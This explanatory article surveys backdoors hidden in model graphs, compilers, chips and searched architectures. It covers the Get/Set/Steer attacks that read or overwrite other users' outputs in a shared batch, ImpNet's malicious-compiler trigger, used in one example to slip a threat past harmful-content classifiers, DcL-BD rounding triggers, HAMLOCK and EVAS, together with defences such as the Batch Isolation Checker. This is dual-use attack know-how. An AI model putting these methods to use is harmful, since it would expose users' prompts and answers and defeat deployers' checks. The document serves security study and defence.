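The trigger is a short command at the start of the prompt. After its first run on a prompt, the model usually receives only the newest token, so a detector that read the input could no longer find the command. The detector built by Küchler and colleagues therefore reads the key cache, which stores values that the model computes for each token and reuses in every later run. It adds up the cached values for the first tokens of the prompt and checks whether the sum is within 0.01 of a stored constant.

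This detector depends on the model's weights, unlike the logic circuits described earlier, because the first layer uses its weights to compute the cached values. Even light fine-tuning of that layer could move the sum out of range. Other prompts could also match by chance. If the sums were spread evenly over a range of 100, about one opening in 5,000 would fall within the accepted window of 0.02. An innocent user could then receive a stranger's answer and report it.

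### How well the attacks work

Küchler and colleagues treat Get and Set as certain to succeed once the trigger fires, because both copy numbers directly. They did not measure a success rate. Their argument holds for the scores, and the attacker's text will match the victim's if the server always picks the highest-scoring token. If the server instead picks at random among the likely tokens, it can pick a different one for the attacker at any step.

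Neither attack by itself reveals what the victim asked. The attacker can use Steer to make the model repeat the prompt in its answer, but that answer goes to the victim, so the attacker would presumably also use Get to read it. The victim might also wonder why the model repeated the question.

To steer the language model Gemma-2B-IT, the researchers paired each of 100 random texts from a public collection of web pages with the answer they wanted. They trained one part of the model on these pairs for ten epochs and froze the rest. The change in that part's weights became the payload, which the graph applies only when the detector fires. The table shows the success rate in the May 2025 version for each layer they changed.

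| Intended answer | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your question is", then the prompt | 51% | 10% | 88% | 8% |
| A request for context, then the prompt | 59% | 74% | 92% | 8% |
| A refusal containing "sorry" | 21% | 9% | 67% | 0% |

Success depends heavily on which layers are changed, with no obvious pattern. Changing layers 6 and 7 together succeeded 93% of the time for the second answer but 7% for the first, although both repeat the prompt. Each figure comes from just 100 samples. The revised version adds tests on two more models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Apertus-8B.

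Get and Set together add 19 operators to a graph that already has more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Küchler and colleagues don't report any measured loss of accuracy or speed, but both losses should be tiny.

### Proving that rows stay separate

The same researchers offer a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, which examines a model's ONNX graph before anyone deploys it. It doesn't look for a trigger. It works out which users' inputs could influence each number in the output, in three stages:

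1. The checker labels every input number with the user it belongs to, say 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob. Weights and other constants get a neutral label.
2. It follows the labels through the graph, using a rule for each operator. A ReLU passes on the label of its input. An addition combines the labels of the two numbers added. A matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers that go into each result, and an operator that only rearranges numbers moves their labels with them.
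3. It compares the labels on the output with the expected ones. Alice's row should carry only the label 1.

Storing a full list of labels for every number in a large batch would take a lot of memory, so Küchler and colleagues store only the lowest and highest label. A number that depends only on Alice's data has the labels (1, 1). Combining it with one of Bob's, which has (2, 2), gives (1, 2). Later steps can lower the first label or raise the second but never make them equal again, so a mixed number stays marked as mixed.

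In the example with Alice and Bob, finding the table's largest score combines both rows, which gives (1, 2). The division then passes this pair to every score, so the checker flags the model. It also flags Get, because the graph can write the victim's scores into the attacker's row.

If every output carries only its own user's label, no user's input can affect another user's answer. Computer scientists call this property non-interference. The proof covers all possible input values, including triggers nobody has thought of, but it has limits:

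- It applies only to the input dimensions that the checker used, such as a particular batch size and prompt length. A backdoor could stay inactive at those dimensions and work at others, so a developer has to check every variant that the server will run.
- It assumes that the compiler and the server carry out the graph faithfully, and it ignores indirect clues such as how long a request takes.
- It says nothing about backdoors that stay within one row. A model that refuses harmless questions or calls every car a BMW would pass.

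The checker can also reject a safe graph. If a graph added Bob's number to Alice's and then subtracted it again, the result would depend only on Alice's number but still carry both labels, because the checker tracks possible influence and doesn't simplify the arithmetic.

The checker can't decide some graphs. It needs a rule for every operator, and ONNX keeps adding operators. It also needs to know the size of every tensor in advance, which rules out models whose tensor sizes depend on the user's data.

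### Accidental leaks in public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. They selected 1,680 model files from the 519 repositories (out of 546) with permissive licences.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proven free of leaks between rows | 361 | 21% |
| Leak between rows | 269 | 16% |
| Neither result | 1,050 | 63% |

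The last row is the total minus the other two rows. A file could drop out at several points, for example if the researchers couldn't set a fixed size for every tensor or the checker had no rule for one of the file's operators.

All 269 leaks came from one standard operator, DynamicQuantizeLinear. It converts ordinary numbers into whole numbers from 0 to 255, which take less memory. To do this, it needs a step size, the gap between neighbouring values that it can represent. ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* defines the step as

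(max(0, largest value) − min(0, smallest value)) / 255,

with the largest and smallest values taken over the whole tensor. If the tensor holds a batch, one user's numbers can change the rounding of everyone else's. Suppose Alice's row is (0.31, 1.00).

| Bob's row | Largest value | Step | Alice's 0.31 becomes | Value after converting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.90) | 1.00 | 0.0039 | 79 | 0.31 |
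| (0.20, 51.00) | 51.00 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |

Bob's large number makes the steps coarser, and Alice's value shifts from 0.31 to 0.40. At most, Alice can learn something about the range of numbers in the batch from the step size. Küchler and colleagues say the leak may be difficult to exploit, and they don't demonstrate an attack that uses it.

These leaks were unintended consequences of design. In their survey, Childress and colleagues give the right count but leave out the 1,680. In a passage on compiler backdoors, they attribute the finding to "misuse" of the operator, which "improperly shared state" between users. However, the operator worked as specified, and it keeps no state. The 16% does not describe ONNX models in general, because the researchers deliberately chose 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and the operator exists to produce 8-bit numbers.

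Developers can avoid the problem without giving up quantization. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* describes a static method that sets the step by running the model on sample data beforehand, so other users' requests can't change it. The dynamic method is usually more accurate but slower, according to the documentation. Developers can also compute a separate step for each part of the tensor, as one of NVIDIA's dynamic quantizers does. This prevents the leak if no part spans two users' rows.

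### A design that makes users compete

Some language models mix rows for a different reason. A mixture-of-experts model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In expert-choice routing, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can push out another's.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can use this competition to read a victim's prompt without a backdoor. The attacker fills an expert's list until one place is left, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the two tokens tie in priority and the expert takes whichever comes first in the batch; otherwise their priorities differ and the order makes no difference. The attacker therefore sends the batch in both orders and checks whether the output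 changes.

The method recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each message was a single common English word, written in a 27-character alphabet. The researchers used only the first two blocks of the model Mixtral-8x7B, set it to use expert-choice routing, and rounded the router's weights to make ties more likely. The attacker also had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could make the server process the victim's message repeatedly. Each character took about 100 queries on average.

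A deliberate backdoor is far more efficient because Get copies the victim's scores at every step of a single request. Yona and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Hayes and colleagues used the same competition to crowd out a victim's tokens and make the answers worse.

### What the server's batching allows

All of these attacks fail if the server never puts two customers' requests in the same batch. A company that runs a model on its own servers exposes its employees' data only to each other. A service that sells access to the public could limit each batch to a single customer's requests, but it would have to run smaller batches or make people wait longer.

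Even if strangers share batches, the attacker can't easily choose a victim. Küchler and colleagues assume that a request's position in the batch is random or at least doesn't depend on its content. Their published example of Get checks the first row for the trigger and copies from the second. In a batch of eight, the attacker's request has a one in eight chance of being in the first row, and a particular victim's request then has a one in seven chance of being in the second. The attack on that person therefore has a one in 56 chance of working in any batch the two share.

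An attacker is much more likely to succeed if any user's data will do. By sending a single request, the attacker can read another user's answer in one batch out of eight. An attacker who sends four of the eight requests succeeds in about 29% of batches, and can keep trying. A more elaborate graph could check every row for the trigger.

The server may also regroup requests while the model is still generating text. The second row could then switch to another person's answer halfway through, and the attacker would receive pieces of several answers.

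Neither Küchler and colleagues nor Yona and colleagues tested a commercial service, so their results don't show how often strangers share a batch in practice. Yona and colleagues suggest that an attacker might influence which requests are batched together by timing their own carefully, but they leave this to future work.

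## How can a compiler or deployment tool turn a clean model into a backdoored one?

A malicious compiler can add a backdoor while preparing a model for deployment, even if the developer's graph and weights are clean. A second kind of attack works even with an official, unmodified compiler. The attacker publishes a model that behaves normally until compilation slightly changes its arithmetic.

### What a compiler does to a model

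A deep learning compiler first imports a model from a framework such as PyTorch as a high-level graph, then rewrites that graph to make it faster. One common rewrite is operator fusion, which replaces several operators with a single one. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example from TVM, an open-source compiler. The original model has two operators, which together compute

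((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0.

TVM replaced them with a single operator that computes

0.1 × x + 0.2.

The fused version reads fewer numbers from memory and starts one routine on the processor instead of two.

Next, the compiler translates each operator into a lower-level form and adapts the calculation to the processor, for example by splitting a long sum between two cores. Finally, it generates machine code, often using a general-purpose tool such as LLVM.

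This machine code is hard to compare with the original model. After fusion, many of the original operators no longer exist separately, and a compiled language model can fill tens of thousands of lines even after a decompiler has made it readable. Most developers assume that compiled code performs the same computation as the original, though Clifford and colleagues write that this is usually impossible to prove.

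Nor can a developer insist on identical outputs, because rewriting the arithmetic changes the rounding. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish three standards that a compiler might meet:

- Semantic equivalence: the compiled model gives exactly the same scores as the original for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence: it gives the same label for every possible input, though the scores may differ slightly.
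- Observable decision equivalence: it gives the same label for every input in a finite sample.

Three image classifiers were compiled with TVM, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch's own compiler, then tested on 100 images for each combination of model, compiler and processor. The compiled models' scores always differed slightly from the originals', but the labels always matched. All three compilers therefore failed the standard of identical scores and met the standard of identical labels on the tested images. Testing can't show whether the labels match on every possible input, because there are too many inputs.

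Chen and colleagues report that the largest score differences were between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The lower figure is surprisingly small for 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the published scale may be wrong. Either way, the differences were too small to change any label in the sample.

### Thompson's argument about compilers

Programmers have known since the 1980s that clean source code does not protect against a malicious compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson described a C compiler that he had altered to detect the source code of Unix's "login" command and deliberately miscompile it (quoted in *Trojan horses*, LeFebvre, 1985). A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations into the new copy whenever it compiled the source code of a C compiler, according to a reader's summary of the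 lecture (*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, 2022). From then on, the source code of the login command and of the compiler can both be clean, and each new compiler will still insert the back door.

### ImpNet: a compiler that adds the backdoor

Clifford and colleagues applied the first of Thompson's steps to neural networks but didn't build the self-copying step. Their attack, ImpNet, uses an altered compiler to add a trigger detector and a payload to each model it compiles.

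Clifford and colleagues describe three ways a victim might encounter a malicious compiler. The victim might download a model that the attacker has already compiled. They might install a prebuilt compiler, or use an online compilation service, without checking its source code. Or the attacker might contribute code to a well-known open-source compiler, such as support for a new type of chip, and hide the attack in it. The last route depends on how carefully the compiler's maintainers review contributions. As evidence that such attacks happen, they cite PyTorch, whose nightly builds included a malicious dependency for several days in December 2022.

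ImpNet's trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a mask, a short list of ones and zeros. An input contains the trigger if some stretch of it has the same value wherever the mask has a 1, and other values wherever the mask has a 0. For the mask 1 0 0 1 0 1, the words "and cold wind and rain and" fit, because "and" is in the first, fourth and sixth places and nowhere else. The numbers 5, 8, 2, 5, 9, 5 also fit, because the attacker doesn't have to choose the repeated value in advance.

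This design suits a compiler because tokenization usually happens before the input reaches the compiled model. The compiler has no record of which number stands for "and", but the detector only has to test which numbers are equal.

Clifford and colleagues tried two versions of the trigger, both of which worked with the same mask, on text classifiers that flag harmful content. In the first, they wrote a threat to blow up buses and trains so that the word "and" appeared at the right intervals, and the classifier no longer flagged it. In the second, they inserted blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces. The tokenizer replaced the affected words with its token for unknown words, and the spacing of those tokens matched the mask. The braille version can turn any existing text into a trigger, but a defender can find it more easily because ordinary text rarely contains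 such characters.

For images, the attacker picks a low-contrast region of 10 by 10 pixels and uses its average colour as the repeated value. The mask determines whether each pixel, in each colour channel, equals that value or differs from it by one step. The change is too small to see. In Clifford and colleagues' example, the pattern is in a cat's front paw, and the model labels the cat a lion.

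### Why black-box tests miss it

Clifford and colleagues argue that black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, can't find ImpNet. The compiled model gives its normal answers to clean inputs, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. The trigger is also very unlikely to occur by chance, and a search of all of Wikipedia found no match for their text trigger. Even a defender who knew how the triggers work would have to guess the mask.

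They measure the difficulty of guessing in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

| Trigger | Calculation | Bits | Possible masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Seven gaps between "and"s, each from 1 to 9 tokens | 22 | About 4.8 million |
| Image | 10 × 10 pixels × 3 colour channels | 300 | About 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

The argument is convincing for images, because no computer could try 10⁹⁰ patterns, but it is much weaker for text. A defender who could test 1,000 texts a second would try all 4.8 million masks in about 80 minutes. This defender would need to know the number of gaps and their maximum length, as Clifford and colleagues assume in their calculation. They claim only that 22 bits would stop a casual defender, and a longer mask would be harder to guess. Their argument relies on the difficulty of guessing and isn't a cryptographic proof.

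### How ImpNet gets into the compiled model

Clifford and colleagues altered the TVM function that builds a model so that it inserts the extra operators into the high-level graph just before TVM translates the graph into its next form. The detector checks each stretch of the input against the mask. The payload then uses multiplication to select either the model's output or the attacker's, like the bypass in DeepPayload.

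Like the logic circuits described earlier, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs and did not reduce accuracy on clean ones. Clifford and colleagues call the effect on running time and resources negligible but give no measurements.

TVM can either save the top-level graph as a readable file for a runtime or compile the whole model into machine code. Clifford and colleagues chose machine code because it would make the graph much harder for a defender to reconstruct.

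Clifford and colleagues then examined an infected copy of the language model BERT with Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs. The top-level structure was unchanged, but one large function called three additional functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The additional functions had descriptive names, one of which included "sliding window", but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove such names. In the same file, 114 other functions already lacked names, and Ghidra assigned them generic ones. Clifford and colleagues conclude that finding the backdoor in compiled code is intractable in general but possible for someone who knows exactly what the attack looks like.

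The table shows where ImpNet is present when the attacker inserts it into the high-level graph.

| What the defender inspects | Is ImpNet present? |
|---|---|
| Training data, architecture definition and trained weights | No |
| Exported model file, before compilation | No |
| Source code of the malicious compiler | Yes |
| The compiler's intermediate representations | Yes, from the point of insertion onwards |
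| Finished machine code | Yes, but hard to recognise |
| Answers to ordinary inputs | No sign of it |

Most victims can't inspect every item in the table. Someone who downloads a compiled model may have only the machine code and the model's outputs. Someone who installs a compiler without its source code may be able to print the intermediate representations, but the malicious compiler produces that printout and could omit the extra operators.

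Clifford and colleagues also designed a version that would be harder to find by analysing the code. Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) would write to the same place in memory, one with the normal answer and the other with the attacker's. The attacker's thread would finish last and overwrite the normal answer only if the trigger was present. The researchers couldn't make this work because TVM ran the threads one after the other.

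### Defences against ImpNet

Clifford and colleagues assessed the main types of backdoor defence by reasoning alone, without experiments. Defences that clean the training data or repair the weights can't help, because ImpNet is in neither. A digital signature on the model confirms who supplied it, but that supplier may have unknowingly used a malicious compiler.

Changing the input is a more promising defense. JPEG compression or random noise could destroy single-step differences between pixel values, and Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that this might disable their image trigger. They suggest that an attacker could respond with an error-correcting code, which repeats information so that it can be recovered if part is lost, but they didn't test this. A developer could also run the model twice, once with added noise, and look for completely different answers, though this would double the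 computation.

A review of the compiler's source code could expose the attack if the attacker had contributed the malicious code to an open project. The reviewer would have to read the code line by line, because automatic tools detect errors such as memory misuse, and ImpNet's code contains no such errors.

Another possible defence is to compile each layer separately. The compiler would then never have both the model's input and its final output, so it couldn't add a direct path between them. Clifford and colleagues think an attacker could get round this too, by making each compiled layer copy the trigger into an unimportant part of its output for the next layer to detect.

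### How rounding can switch a backdoor on

ImpNet requires a malicious compiler. Chen and colleagues asked whether an official compiler could activate a backdoor, and built an attack called DcL-BD (deep learning compiler backdoor) that depends on rounding.

Computers store most fractions approximately. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a simpler computer keeps only three significant digits. A neuron in the cat-and-dog network adds three numbers, subtracts 1.00 and applies a ReLU. The original model adds the numbers from left to right, while the compiled model adds the last two first. The next layer multiplies the neuron's output by 1,000 and adds it to the score for "dog", which is otherwise 2. The score for "cat" is always 4.

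| Numbers to add | Model | Rounded sum | Neuron's output | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 0.500, 0.004, 0.004 | Original | 0.508 | 0 | 2 | Cat |
| Clean: 0.500, 0.004, 0.004 | Compiled | 0.508 | 0 | 2 | Cat |
| Triggered: 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 | Original | 1.00 | 0 | 2 | Cat |
| Triggered: 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 | Compiled | 1.01 | 0.01 | 12 | Dog |

In the third row, the computer rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 after each addition, so the two small numbers have no effect on the sum. In the fourth row, it adds the small numbers first to get 0.008, and 1.008 rounds up to 1.01. The clean input is too far below the threshold for rounding to matter. The trigger raises the sum to the threshold, where the order of the additions determines whether the neuron switches on.

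Real rounding differences are far smaller than 0.01, so the attacker has to find a suitable threshold and train the later layers to respond to it. Chen and colleagues split each model at its first activation layer, where a function such as ReLU is applied, and prepared it in three steps:

1. They adjusted the trigger, a small square in the corner of the image, so that it would produce larger values in the first part of the model than clean images do.
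2. They ran clean and triggered images through the original and compiled versions of the first part. They then searched for a threshold that, as far as possible, only triggered images in the compiled version would exceed, and set the model's biases accordingly.
3. They trained the second part of the model to give the attacker's label in that one case and the correct label in the other three.

The compiled version of the model can't calculate gradients, so the attacker can't train it directly. Instead, the attacker trains the second part of the original model, which works because the compiled and original versions give nearly the same output for the same input. The attacker also needs a copy of the victim's compiler, but many compilers are public.

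### Results for DcL-BD

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers on both a CPU and a GPU, for a total of 36 combinations. The table gives the range of results for each classifier. Trigger success is the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label.

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy of prepared model | Trigger success before compilation | Trigger success after compilation |
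|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 87.4–87.8% | 10.4–10.8% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 90.1–92.8% | 9.7–10.0% | 100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 76.1–76.4% | 1.3–1.5% | 99.99–100% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 72.5–73.0% | 1.0–1.1% | 99.94–99.98% |
| ResNet34, TinyImageNet | 67.1% | 65.5–66.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 99.88–100% |
| ResNeXt29, TinyImageNet | 65.7% | 63.5–63.8% | 0.6–1.1% | 96.64–100% |

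Before compilation, the trigger worked about as often as random guessing would, which is 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. After compilation, it almost always worked, though the 100% success rate given in the abstract is slightly too high for some combinations. According to the abstract, the original and compiled models also always agreed on clean images, but the detailed results include up to nine disagreements in 10,000 images. Neither difference would matter much to an attacker.

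The preparation lowers accuracy somewhat, by up to about three percentage points for VGG16. A victim would probably not notice the drop without a clean version of the same model for comparison. Four backdoor detectors also gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models.

In smaller tests, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images with two more compilers, NVIDIA's TensorRT and one built on the MLIR framework. It also succeeded about 99% of the time on the text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa. These results suggest the weakness comes from rounding in general rather than a fault in one compiler.

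The attacker doesn't always need to know which compiler the victim uses. Chen and colleagues prepared a VGG19 model for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time in all six combinations of compiler and processor, though attacks on other models transferred less well. They could also restrict an attack to one combination. The attack on one ConvNet model succeeded 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and about 10.8% of the time in the other five combinations, so a developer who tested the model only in those five would miss the backdoor.

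Because the attack depends on exact rounding, it could also be fragile. Chen and colleagues report using one release of each of the three main compilers. A later release that added numbers in a different order could presumably disable the backdoor.

### Is DcL-BD an architectural backdoor?

DcL-BD is a weight-level backdoor under the definition used here. The attacker changes weights and biases but adds no operators or connections, so retraining from scratch would remove it. Like an architectural backdoor, it depends on the structure of the computation graph, because it works only when the compiler reorganises the graph's calculations. However, the model learns its malicious response to that change during training.

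Fine-tuning greatly weakened the backdoor, as one would expect of one stored in the weights. The success rate fell from 100% to 24.4% for ConvNet, from 100% to 18.4% for VGG16 and from 99.99% to 4.8% for ResNet18. These rates are still above the 10%, 10% and 1.1% for clean models, and Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone is not a sufficient defence. But a trigger that works on less than a quarter of images has lost most of its value to an attacker. The logic circuits described earlier still work after fine-tuning.

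Switching to a trusted compiler, which removes ImpNet, doesn't reliably help here because the compiler was never malicious.

### A search for natural triggers

Chen and colleagues then examined 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, from organisations such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, to see whether compilation could change the predictions of models that no attacker had modified.

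The researchers started from 100 ordinary photographs and adjusted them until a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the predicted label. When the original and compiled models disagreed about a picture, the researchers replaced its less important pixels with random values, continuing as long as the change of label still occurred at least 80% of the time. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger and found one in 31 of the 100 models.

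This confirms that compilers don't guarantee decision equivalence, even for popular models. But the finding is less like a backdoor than the word "trigger" suggests, because no attacker chose the wrong label and the original model was almost undecided between the two answers. The triggers are also large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels. If the picture measured 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such models, about half of it had to stay fixed.

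The 80% figure is also hard to explain, because random changes to thousands of pixels would normally alter the scores far more than rounding does and so break the near-tie. Chen and colleagues don't say why the near-tie survives. Their search is therefore good evidence that compilation can change the label on a carefully constructed picture, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could exploit this in an ordinary model.

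### Moving the payload into the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the custom chip that runs it. The attacker, a hardware manufacturer who receives the model for deployment, alters up to three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger is present, and adds two small circuits to the chip. One circuit checks a few bits of those neurons' outputs, and the other raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. In tests on four image datasets, the altered model without the circuits gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered images. With the circuits, the success rate was 100% for the versions that altered one neuron and between 93% and 100% for the version that altered three. The circuits increased the chip's area by at most 0.1%, and its power use by up to 3.4% in the smallest design and no more than 0.05%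 in the other two. These area and power figures come from design software, not manufactured chips. HAMLOCK isn't an architectural backdoor, because the network's graph stays the same, but even a complete inspection of the model's operators would miss the payload. The published tests cover only image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security in June 2026 that the group was developing similar attacks on language models (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*).

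## Can automated architecture search produce backdoor-prone networks?

Automated architecture search can find networks that an attacker can fool more easily than ordinary ones, even after the victim trains them from scratch on clean data. In the main published attack of this kind, the retrained network gave the attacker's answer on 65% of triggered images in the easiest test, but ordinary networks did the same on 31% to 45% of them, so the architecture explains only part of the result.

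### How a search chooses a structure

Neural architecture search tries many structures and keeps the one with the best score. Many methods search only for a small block, called a cell, and build the whole network by repeating it.

NATS-Bench, a standard benchmark for architecture search, uses cells with four nodes and a connection from each node to every later one, which makes six connections. Each connection holds one of five operators: a 1 by 1 convolution, a 3 by 3 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection (which passes the data on unchanged), or nothing. This gives 5⁶, or 15,625, candidate cells. A simple search could train a network from each candidate, measure its accuracy on held-out images, and return the most accurate one.

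An attacker could change the score used to rank candidate architectures so that the search favours vulnerable structures. The selected cell would contain only ordinary operators and no built-in trigger detector, but its structure would make the trained network more likely to respond to the attacker's trigger. The attack would still depend on the weights learned in the victim's training, unlike the hand-built detectors in earlier sections, which work with any weights.

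Architecture search may favour vulnerable networks even when nobody has tampered with it. Pang, Xi and colleagues studied ten popular search methods in *On the Security Risks of AutoML* and found that the resulting models tended to be more vulnerable to attacks than hand-designed models. One possible reason is that many searches evaluate candidates after only brief training. This favours structures that learn quickly, which may also be easier to attack.

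### A failed attempt with DARTS

After building their checkerboard detector by hand, Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried to find a backdoored architecture automatically. They used DARTS (differentiable architecture search), which trains a single large network instead of scoring candidate architectures one by one. Every connection in this network contains all the candidate operators, mixed in adjustable proportions. Gradient descent adjusts these proportions along with the weights, and at the end DARTS keeps the operators with the largest proportions.

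The researchers added a "backdoor loss" to the search:

L_trig(w′, α) − L_val(w′, α).

Here α stands for the operator proportions and w′ for the network's weights after one more training step. L_val is the error on a set of ordinary images, and L_trig the error on the same images with the trigger added. Bober-Irizar and colleagues write that this loss is negative if the trigger makes the network perform worse. The printed formula gives the opposite sign, so they presumably minimised L_val − L_trig. They had first tried maximising L_trig alone, but that produced networks that performed badly on every image.

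On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the search moved the loss in the intended direction, but only to about −0.03 in the plotted results. With the usual loss for classifiers, a change of that size would lower the probability of the correct digit from 99% to 96%, for example, so the network would still nearly always choose the right one. Fine-tuning then removed the backdoors within a few epochs, except those with triggers outside the range of real data, such as negative pixel values where all normal pixels are positive. Training can't correct the network's response to values that are absent from the training data, but an ordinary image file can't contain these values either.

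Bober-Irizar and colleagues blame the search space, which they consider too limited to express a working backdoor. This is plausible because DARTS chooses among convolutions, pooling and skip connections, and adds the results wherever connections meet. It has no exponential function, no sign function and no way to multiply two results, and the hand-built detectors relied on these. The researchers expect that richer search spaces, such as those of randomly wired networks, could contain stronger backdoors, but they did not test any.

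### EVAS: a search for networks that are easy to fool

Pang, Li and colleagues had more success with a different kind of trigger in *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022). They published a revised version of the paper at the ICLR conference in 2023 as *The Dark Side of AutoML*. In their attack, EVAS ("exploitable and vulnerable arch search"), the attacker publishes only an architecture, and the victim trains it on clean data. They argue that people have a reason to accept such an architecture because running their own search is expensive.

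**The trigger generator.** The attacker keeps a second network, which produces a different trigger for each image. It takes an image x and returns a pattern p and a mask m, and the marked image is

x · (1 − m) + p · m.

If a pixel has the value 0.2, the pattern has 0.8 and the mask has 0.25, the new value is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. The attacker trains the generator so that the victim's network assigns the marked images to a chosen class.

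Pang and colleagues chose this design because a single fixed trigger would need a detector in the architecture. They also write, incorrectly, that hand-built detectors need poisoned training data. The checkerboard detector works in networks that the victim trains honestly.

EVAS scores each candidate by giving it random weights and estimating how easily a generator could learn to control its output. A more direct test would be to train the candidate, train a generator against it, and count how often the triggers work, but this would take far too long for thousands of candidates.

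The calculation starts with a table J, which records how much each of the network's outputs would change if each of the generator's parameters rose slightly. Multiplying J by its own transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. The score is the matrix's condition number,

κ = λ_max / λ_min,

where λ_max and λ_min are its largest and smallest eigenvalues. These describe how quickly gradient descent can change different combinations of outputs.

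Suppose the generator has two parameters, each affecting a different output. If both effects have size 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, and κ is 1. If the second effect has size 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and κ is 100. Gradient descent would then correct the first output about 100 times faster than the second, so training would be slow. A low κ therefore suggests that the architecture is easy to attack. EVAS averages the kernel over different random weights because the attacker doesn't know which weights the victim will end up with.

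**The selection.** The search uses the NATS-Bench cells and works like breeding:

1. It scores 50 random cells.
2. It draws 10 of them at random and picks the one with the lowest κ.
3. It copies that cell, replaces one operator at random, scores the result and puts it in the place of the oldest cell in the pool.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 4,000 times and returns the cell with the lowest score found.

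The search therefore scores at most 4,050 cells, about a quarter of the space.

### Does the score predict success?

Pang and colleagues checked the score by training 900 random architectures, each with its own trigger generator. They report a strong negative correlation between κ and attack success, but only a limited one between κ and accuracy on clean images. The limited correlation with accuracy matters to an attacker because few people would use an inaccurate network.

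The relationship between κ and attack success looks weaker in a smaller set of results. Pang and colleagues took the cell EVAS had found and varied the operators on two of its connections, which gave 25 cells. The original had the lowest κ (3.48), the highest attack success (81.5%) and the highest clean accuracy (94.3%). But the published values for all 25 give a correlation of only about −0.47 between κ and attack success, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The cell with the second-lowest κ, 3.68, had a success rate of 47%, while another with a κ of 20.51 reached 51%.

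### Results on three datasets

The main tests compare the EVAS cell with ResNet18 and two randomly chosen cells on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet16 (images of 16 by 16 pixels in 120 classes). For each entry in the table, Pang and colleagues trained the network on clean data, then trained a generator against the finished network. The first figure is accuracy on clean images, and the second is the attack success rate.

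| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS | 94.3% / 81.5% | 71.5% / 61.0% | 45.9% / 55.8% |
| ResNet18 | 96.1% / 59.7% | 78.1% / 53.5% | 47.6% / 42.3% |
| Random cell 1 | 91.9% / 53.2% | 67.1% / 42.4% | 39.3% / 37.5% |
| Random cell 2 | 92.1% / 47.0% | 67.2% / 47.2% | 39.5% / 32.2% |

EVAS found its cell on CIFAR-10, and that cell was also the most vulnerable of the four on the other two datasets. This supports the claim that the cell's structure matters, although the attacker trained a new generator for each dataset.

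In the published scenario, the attacker never sees the victim's weights, so the first table does not represent it fairly. Pang and colleagues came closer in a second test, in which they kept the generator unchanged but reset the network's weights and retrained the network on the same dataset. They also tried fine-tuning without a reset. This table gives the attack success rates.

| Network | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, retrained |
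|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS | 74.4% | 64.6% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 | 53.9% | 31.2% | 50.4% | 44.4% |
| Random cell 1 | 45.8% | 39.7% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
| Random cell 2 | 45.2% | 45.0% | 25.4% | 39.2% |

The EVAS cell again comes first in every column. But its success on CIFAR-10 falls by 17 points after retraining, while the hand-built logic circuits lose nothing. The test also assumes that the attacker can prepare the generator with the victim's training data or very similar data.

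In a further experiment, the attacker could also poison the victim's fine-tuning data. Marking as little as 0.01% of the images, or five in 50,000, raised the success rate to about 100% without affecting clean accuracy. However, the resulting backdoor is at least partly in the weights. Pang and colleagues also report this test only for EVAS, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary network would have been harder to poison.

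They also tested three defences:

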